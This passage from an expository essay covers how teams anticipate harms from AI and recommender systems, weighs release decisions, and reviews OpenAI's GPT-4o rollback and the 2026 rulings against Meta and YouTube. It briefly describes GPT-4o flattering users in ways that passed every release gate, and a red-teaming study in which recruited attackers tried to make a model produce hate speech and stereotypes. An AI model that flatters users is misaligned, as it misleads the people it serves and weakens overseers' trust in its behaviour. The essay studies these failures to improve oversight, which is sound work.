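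*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier studies in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. Anticipating harm involves both kinds of work. Several different perspectives may help a team estimate how many users will become dependent on a chatbot. Working out whether a reward signal can be gamed is a technical problem, and even a varied team will probably fail at it if no one on the team understands the training process.

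### Failures of imagination

Studies of how researchers try to anticipate harms suggest that many teams make little effort to do so. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 papers written for NeurIPS 2020, which required broader impact statements. They take the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for overly simple visions of the future.

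In some statements, "benefits" meant benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" meant obstacles to deployment or disasters on the scale of war. Others claimed that theoretical work had no consequences to discuss, or placed all responsibility on engineers who might later misuse it. The people left out of the statements typically belonged to minority groups. The researchers add that a system can also affect people who neither build nor use it, such as a lecturer whom students rate on a website or a musician whose songs a streaming service ranks. Better statements covered several groups of people, gave concrete examples of failure and acknowledged uncertainty.

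Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that people miss harms through a failure of imagination. But the authors they studied also had little incentive to write about harm, and the evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities. All of them said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time considering such consequences, and four said they spent none.

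Several participants thought good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although the American rules for these boards cover only effects on the people who take part in a study, not on wider society. Junior researchers expected their supervisors to spot problems, while a full professor said that junior faculty were too busy to think about them. One group expected little interest when it released a demonstration, but the public sent more than a million adversarial inputs, and the group spent nights repairing the system.

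Many interviewees believed that more varied collaborators would help. One had learned a lot from working with a disabled researcher on technology for disabled people. Another attributed a result that users found "deeply offensive" to her team's lack of diversity. These accounts make it plausible that varied teams help, but nobody knows what a different team would have noticed in the second case, or how many varied teams have missed something similar. The interviews are stronger evidence about time and incentives, and a team under pressure to publish quickly may not use the knowledge it already has.

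Few studies have tested whether people's backgrounds affect the harms they foresee. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) proposes a survey and interviews on how practitioners' experiences, employers and news reading shape their idea of harm, but it is a research plan and has no results. To show why the question matters, the paper cites her earlier work, in which 69% of real-world AI harms arose when people interacted with a system, whereas fewer than 10% of safety evaluations address such harms. It also cites a review which found that researchers usually test whether tools for anticipating harm are easy to use, not whether they work.

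Comparisons between experts, developers and lay people are even rarer. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) compares developers' concerns with records of incidents. More than half of the incidents involved unreliable models, and 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance on the software. The comparison can show whether developers worry about the kinds of failure that get reported, but journalists may overlook the same slow harms that developers do.

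A more useful study would randomly assign people to teams of different composition, then compare the harms each team predicted before a release with what happened. Nobody seems to have done this, so claims that a particular kind of team predicts harms better rest on indirect evidence. AHA! and Farsight also still need their predictions compared with what happened after release.

### Domain experts as data collectors

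Domain knowledge is more obviously connected to proxy failures, because many of these failures depend on facts that are well known outside the team. Anyone who has worked in a clinic knows that a billing code is recorded only if a patient turns up. But developers often ask people with such knowledge for data instead of advice.

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The projects depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but the developers treated them as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts, calling them lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them. The researchers call this *deskilling* because it reduces skilled people to supplying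 examples for a machine. They recommend that experts help create both the datasets and the models.

Deskilling, or treating people with expertise as mere data collectors, can hide a bad proxy. Suppose a company pays farmers for each photograph of a diseased leaf. A farmer may know that the worst-affected plants never appear in the photographs because growers pull them up immediately. If the farmer's job is only to upload pictures, nobody asks about this, and a manager who sees few severe cases may conclude that the farmers are being careless. The apparent carelessness may be the best available clue that the data don't measure what the team thinks they do.

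Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's study shows that a project can include an expert without using what the expert knows. However, they interviewed only developers, and they didn't measure whether projects that gave experts a larger role caused less harm.

Even a developer who wants advice may struggle to get it. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) compares two AI projects at a multinational fashion company, based on four years of fieldwork. The developers had no authority over the company's domain experts, so they couldn't order the experts to explain how they worked. A buyer with collections to finish has little reason to spend a week teaching a program to do part of the job. A team that needs the experts' knowledge probably has to pay for their time and give them some influence over the result.

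Experts also share blind spots. The Society of Actuaries judged health scores by how well they predicted cost, so insurance specialists had approved the label that led to sick patients being overlooked. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o's tone but did not identify it as flattery. Training gives people in the same field similar habits, so a second actuary would probably have added less than a community nurse. A team should therefore identify which domains it needs to cover. For a score that selects patients, these include insurance, medicine and the daily work of getting people to appointments.

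### Matching raters to the groups concerned

Personal experience can also be a form of domain knowledge. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested its effect in a red-teaming exercise, recruiting 225 people to attack a language model and 286 to judge the resulting 8,360 conversations. Attackers received specific instructions, such as to make the model produce a stereotype about a particular ethnic group and gender. Two people then judged whether the model had broken the relevant rule. If they strongly disagreed, a third person read their reasons and gave another judgement.

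For conversations about a demographic group, the judges normally belonged to that group. The researchers also collected judgements from outsiders for comparison:

| Rule | Outsiders who thought the model broke it | Group members who thought the model broke it | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 41% | 44% | Yes (p = 0.37) |

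(The paper also combines the two rules, but it gives the outsiders' combined rate as 39% in one place and 30% in another, so the separate rates are a better guide.)

Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Neither pattern is simply an error, and a panel of outsiders alone would have missed some of what group members saw. But objecting more often doesn't prove that a rater is more accurate, because there is no independent answer to check against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people's judgements about offence to their own group have more legitimacy, which is a moral argument as well as a statistical one.

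People were not detectably better at getting the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about their own group than about others. This suggests that a team with a limited budget should match its judges to the groups being attacked before it matches its attackers. The exercise also used doctors and fact-checkers to judge answers in their own fields, but it didn't compare them with lay people, so it didn't measure what their professional knowledge added.

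The results also give reason not to treat one person as the voice of a group. Even among group members, only half thought the model had broken the hate speech rule, and membership changed that share by just nine percentage points. Agreement between judges was moderate across the whole exercise (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The only woman or the only Muslim on a review panel may hold a view that most of her group doesn't share, and her colleagues won't know it. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted.

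A well-chosen panel can still spend its time on the wrong questions. Weidinger and colleagues compared the conversations from their exercise with ones that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with just over 1% of those from the exercise. The list of rules was chosen before any of the judges arrived. The exercise was meant to cover hate speech, stereotypes and a few other subjects, so the difference doesn't mean it failed at what it set out to do. But flattery and bad advice would be more likely to turn up in the conversations that it hardly sampled.

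### Involving affected people early enough

The people a system will affect may know about harms that no record contains. Starbucks staff could have told the company how short-notice shifts affect childcare, which the scheduling program had no data on. Affected people also have a stronger claim to be heard than outside experts do, because they will bear the consequences.

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) say that a team should decide who takes part before it predicts anything. Their example is a chatbot that the US Department of Veterans Affairs might offer to veterans waiting to see a counsellor. They expect that including transgender veterans and social scientists would bring up risks such as the chatbot excluding people because of their identity. A wider view of the system might also reveal that managers could treat heavy use as a reason to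 cut in-person counselling. Heavy use would then be a proxy for good care, and a misleading one if veterans used the chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.

The example is hypothetical, including the participants and what they say. It illustrates how participation could help but isn't evidence that it does. Real participants might raise different risks or miss these. They also see only part of what happens. A patient passed over because of a score may never learn that the score exists, and nobody can tell from their own treatment alone whether two groups are treated differently on average.

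Participation can achieve more when it starts early. A patient panel that meets a month before launch can ask for clearer wording or a better appeals process, but by then the hospital has bought the claims data and trained the model to predict costs. A member who asks why the score ignores people who can't reach a clinic is in effect asking for a new project, and the hospital has good reason to say it is too late. If the member asked in the first week, the team might change the label with little extra work.

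Involving people early can still exploit them. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the term "expert", repeats a warning by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that participation may extract knowledge from people without giving them power, particularly when the main aim is to improve a system's performance. Panel members who can't see whether or how their advice was used have some reason to suspect this.

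### What a team could do differently

The evidence supports some changes much better than others:

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an unrepresentative sample before relying on reminders or on programmers' backgrounds | The randomised experiment by Cowgill and colleagues | Strong for biased samples, untested for a badly chosen target |
| Ask people who create or use the records what the proposed target leaves out | Cases such as the health score, and interviews by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan | Moderate: a clear mechanism and real cases, but no trial |
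| Have several members of a group judge outputs about that group | The comparison by Weidinger and colleagues | Moderate for hate speech, weak for other harms |
| Combine predictions from people of different backgrounds | Correlated errors in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues | Moderate for accuracy, but shared bias remains |
| Have people from different disciplines list harms separately, then compare lists | The mechanism that Hong and Page describe, and researchers' own accounts | Weak: plausible, with no direct test |
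| Involve affected people before anyone fixes the goal or the target | The argument by Katzman and colleagues, and anecdotes from Do and colleagues | Weak as evidence of better foresight |

Quick steps are worth taking even when the evidence for them is weak. Writing separate lists takes an hour and keeps junior staff from simply agreeing with their supervisor. Asking a billing clerk how a code gets into the database takes about as long. Recruiting a large panel takes more work, and a team that does so should record which harms each member raised and which later occurred, since hardly anyone has collected such data.

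People affected by a system have a reasonable claim to a say in what risks a company takes with their health or their jobs, even if they foresee no more harms than the engineers do. A team that accepts this claim has to invite them before it chooses a proxy, so that they have the chance to change the goal.

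## From a warning to a release decision

A team that foresees a harm still has to decide whether to release the system. The warning may be wrong, and a delay makes users wait for improvements and may let rivals get ahead. The people who judge the warning often also stand to gain from the release, as they did at Facebook in 2020.

### What a tester's unease is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of updates to an assistant are harmful. Testers voice unease about 60% of the harmful updates and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are harmful and 30 of those make testers uneasy, but so do 95 harmless ones. The chance that an update is harmful, given that testers are uneasy about it, is therefore

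30 / (30 + 95) = 24%.

The update is probably fine, but the decision also depends on what is at stake. With a 24% chance of harm, a delay that costs D and would prevent a harm that costs H is worthwhile when 0.24 × H is greater than D, or when H is more than about 4.2 times D. If a week's delay costs $1 million, the company should wait if the harm would cost more than about $4.2 million. When testers have no complaints, the chance of harm is only 2.3%, and the harm would have to cost about 44 times as much as the delay, so a vague remark that something feels off makes a delay worthwhile for a harm about one-tenth as costly.

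A delay prevents harm only if someone uses the time to find the fault. If a week of extra testing would catch half of the harmful updates, the harm has to be at least 8.3 times as bad as the delay to justify waiting.

Good results from a trial on users may not be much reassurance. If the feared harm is a crash, perhaps 80% of harmless updates would do well in the trial but only 20% of harmful ones. A good result would then cut the chance of harm from 24% to about 7%. If the feared harm is flattery, users may like the harmful updates more. Suppose 95% of those do well, compared with 80% of the harmless ones. A good result would then raise the chance of harm slightly, to 27%. (Both calculations assume that testers' unease and trial results are independent, once one knows whether an update is harmful.)

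The people deciding may also bear only part of the harm from a mistake. If a company bears all of the loss from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a release, waiting is in its interest only when the harm is at least about 42 times as large as the loss. When the harm is between 4.2 and 42 times as large, the company gains by launching even though a delay would be better overall. A safety reviewer may have the opposite bias, because someone who is blamed for every harm but never for a needless delay will tend to block updates that carry very little risk.

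These percentages are invented, but a company can estimate its own if it records testers' doubts before each launch and later notes which updates did harm.

### Who can block a release, and on what evidence

A *release gate* is a check that a system must pass before release, or a person who must approve the release. Many checks are not gates, because nobody has to act on the results. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning users could pass every gate.

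A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a financial incentive to dismiss warnings about it. An outsider has less of a stake but may not understand the product well enough to tell a serious fault from a trivial one. One reasonable compromise is to let a reviewer outside the product team hold a release for a few days, and let a senior executive override the hold only by signing a written explanation. Because the hold would be short, the reviewer could use it on a suspicion, and the signed explanation would record who had dismissed a warning and why.

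The company also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a reviewer must prove that an update is harmful, most uncertain warnings will not stop a release. But requiring the product team to prove safety would block almost every update, since no trial of ordinary size can rule out rare harms. It seems sensible to demand more evidence of safety when a harm would be severe or hard to reverse, and to accept more doubt when staff could quickly notice and undo it.

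Doubts that nobody can yet measure are the hardest to weigh in a launch meeting, because the case for release usually comes with precise figures. A tester's unease is more useful as a reason to run a specific test than as something to average with those figures. With GPT-4o, a complaint about tone could have prompted a test for sycophancy. A manager can ask each tester separately what might go wrong and for whom, before anyone shows them the metrics.

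### OpenAI's promises after the rollback

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop the launch. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts in April could have been enough to block the release.

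The company made several smaller promises as well. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it said it would now explain even subtle updates and their known limitations. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others:

| Promise | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour, even when metrics look good | An account of a launch it held back, with the behaviour and the evidence that decided it |
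| Test for sycophancy before release | Results for successive versions on the same test |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model first | A public invitation to take part |
| Explain updates and their limitations | Release notes that describe weaknesses as well as improvements |

Some later research is consistent with the promises. OpenAI's 2026 work on replaying real conversations shows that the company was measuring behaviour much more broadly than it had in April 2025. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour much less often than GPT-4o, though most of the test conversations came from people whom GPT-4o had already served badly.

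Neither study shows whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch. Better training could have produced the improvement without any new check on releases. Holding back a model because it might help with cyberattacks would also be weak evidence, since OpenAI already treated such risks as grounds for blocking a release. In its promise, the company did not specify who would give the approval or how serious a doubt would have to be. The best evidence would be a case where OpenAI delayed a launch because testers were uneasy, even though the metrics were good.

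### The 2026 rulings against Meta and YouTube

If a company's own checks fail, a court may judge the release decision years later. In 2026, the first of thousands of American lawsuits over social media and young people's mental health reached verdicts.

| Date | Decision | Amount | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | A New Mexico jury finds that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law | $375 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
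| 25 March | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million | Both companies have begun appeals |
| 6 August | A New Mexico judge rules that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| 26 August | Meta settles a federal case with most US states | Up to $17 billion over ten years | The judge has approved the settlement |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* reports that the jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube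 joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't settle the scientific dispute about social media's average effect on teenagers.

In New Mexico, the jury found 75,000 violations, and the $375 million was the maximum penalty. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid then found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had contributed to depression, self-harm and other problems. Most of the $567 million is for treatment.

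Biedscheid came close to describing a proxy failure when he wrote that Meta's platforms are a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers (Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*). He compared the company to a factory and the harm to pollution.

However, the judge did not order Meta to change its algorithm. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Another reason he gave was that restricting features Meta's competitors also use would put the company at a disadvantage (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for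 Meta*, 2026).

He instead ordered limits on some of the effects. Meta must limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, stop sending them notifications at night and during school, and hide the number of likes on their posts. The order set no deadline. These limits resemble the lower bound on an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They may keep a teenager's sleep or free time above some level, but Meta can still optimize its ranking for engagement as strongly as before within the 90 hours.

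The federal settlement went further. Meta denied the states' allegations but agreed to let young users switch to a feed not chosen by a personalised algorithm, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). It also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. In a settlement, a company can agree to changes that a court might not have the power to impose.

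### Free speech and the appeals

Meta responded publicly to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The company says it has spent more than a decade building safety tools. YouTube argues that the case rests on a misunderstanding of its product, which it calls a streaming platform, not social media.

Some harsh critics of Meta also dislike the verdicts. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company but argues that the plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over design instead of content. He asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of drying paint. He says nobody would get addicted to it, and concludes that the content causes the harm. He fears lawyers will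 use the same theory against small forums and search engines, which also have to decide how to display what people post.

The thought experiment shows that design does no harm without content, but it doesn't show that design makes no difference, and the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues suggests that ranking does. Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Masnick quotes, makes the better argument that a platform's offering consists of other people's posts, so deciding how to present them is an editorial decision. This objection is weaker against a limit on 2 a.m. notifications than against an order to rank posts differently. That makes a proxy objective harder for courts to correct, because the ranking formula contains the proxy and is also the part of the design with the strongest claim to protection as speech.

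Appeals courts have not yet settled the question. New Mexico's attorney general expects Meta's appeal there to take "months, if not years". The second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether another jury would agree with the first, but Meta and then Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with both plaintiffs during or just before jury selection. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports the last of these settlements, on 2 November. A week later, a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, as Curley (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

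The dispute now also involves legislation. From January 2027, a California law would bar platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay or feeds based on their personal data. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November to block it, again citing the First Amendment and Section 230, and no court had ruled by 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026).

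### Does liability encourage foresight?

Liability should make companies more careful because it makes them pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. In the earlier example, a company that bore the full cost of a harm would delay an uneasy launch once that cost reached 4.2 times the cost of waiting, instead of 42 times.

But the amounts have to be large enough to matter. Meta had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025, so it takes in $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The federal settlement would cost up to $1.7 billion a year, while Meta's recent profit was about $16 billion a quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that it was "hardly a body blow". The thousands of remaining cases could change this. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. But Meta would have to pay years after the launches, when the managers who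 approved them may have left.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm, depending on what the law punishes. Suppose there is a 24% chance that a feature will do $100 million of damage. A study costing $1 million would reveal the problem, and a repair costing $5 million would remove it. The table gives the company's expected costs under two simplified rules, assuming that victims always win when the rule allows:

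| The company's choice | It pays only for harms it knew about | It pays for harms it should have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the study | $0 | $24 million |
| Do the study and repair any fault | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Do the study and release regardless | $25 million | $25 million |

If a company is liable only for harms it knew about, its cheapest choice is not to investigate. If it is also liable for harms it should have foreseen, the study saves it almost $22 million. Negligence law is closer to the right-hand column, so the Los Angeles verdict gives companies some reason to investigate. But plaintiffs use internal research to prove what a company knew, and juries can award punitive damages. Staff who expect their managers to ignore a bad result therefore have a reason not to write it down.

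Evidence from the states' trial suggests this happens. Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that Instagram's in-house lawyers removed data from a teen-safety presentation before showing it to the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that he had not known this. If so, fear of liability kept information from someone who could have acted on it.

Companies can also try to keep research confidential by involving lawyers, since communications made to get legal advice are usually protected. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its claims of such protection for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual abbreviation for attorney-client privilege (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). In November plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging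 that Meta had wrongly withheld tens of thousands of documents (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*). These are one side's accusations against one company, so they can't show how common the practice is, but they do show that the incentive to hide findings is not just theoretical.

Avoiding records isn't safe for a company either, because staff remember what they saw. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Facebook, testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed.

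### Audits and published reports

An outside auditor can ask for measurements that a company would rather not take, which makes bad news harder to avoid. Meta's settlement with the states requires an independent auditor who has wide access to the company's information and can speak to the attorneys general. This is probably a stronger check than a review by a consultant who reports only to the company. But the audit covers products that millions of teenagers already use, and staff may write less down if they expect the attorneys general to read it. The auditor will be more useful if Meta has to maintain certain measurements whatever the results, such as measurements of the well-being of heavy users under 18.

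Published reports have a similar weakness, because a company can choose what to describe. The New Mexico order requires Meta to report publicly twice a year on its progress in making the changes. Meta could show in such a report that it sends no notifications at night without showing whether teenagers sleep better, so compliance may itself become a poor proxy for safety.

Penalties for misleading statements help with this, but they may also make companies vaguer. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that the states showed Instagram had promoted its "Take a Break" feature although an internal document put its use at 1.8% of teenagers. The settlement now bars Meta from making deceptive claims about its safety features. A company under such a rule can publish the usage figure, or it can stop publishing anything specific enough to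 be false. The European and Canadian assessment duties make it harder to say nothing because they require a document, though that document may not reveal much.

Regulators could reduce the temptation by requiring a company to file its questions and tests before it has any results, so that it could not quietly drop a study that went badly. Courts could also reduce penalties for companies that recorded a risk and seriously tried to fix it, but not for those that recorded it and did nothing. Nobody has shown that this combination would work for feeds or assistants. It would at least make the middle row of the table the cheapest choice, and a tester's note that "this feels off" would help the company's defence as well as its users.
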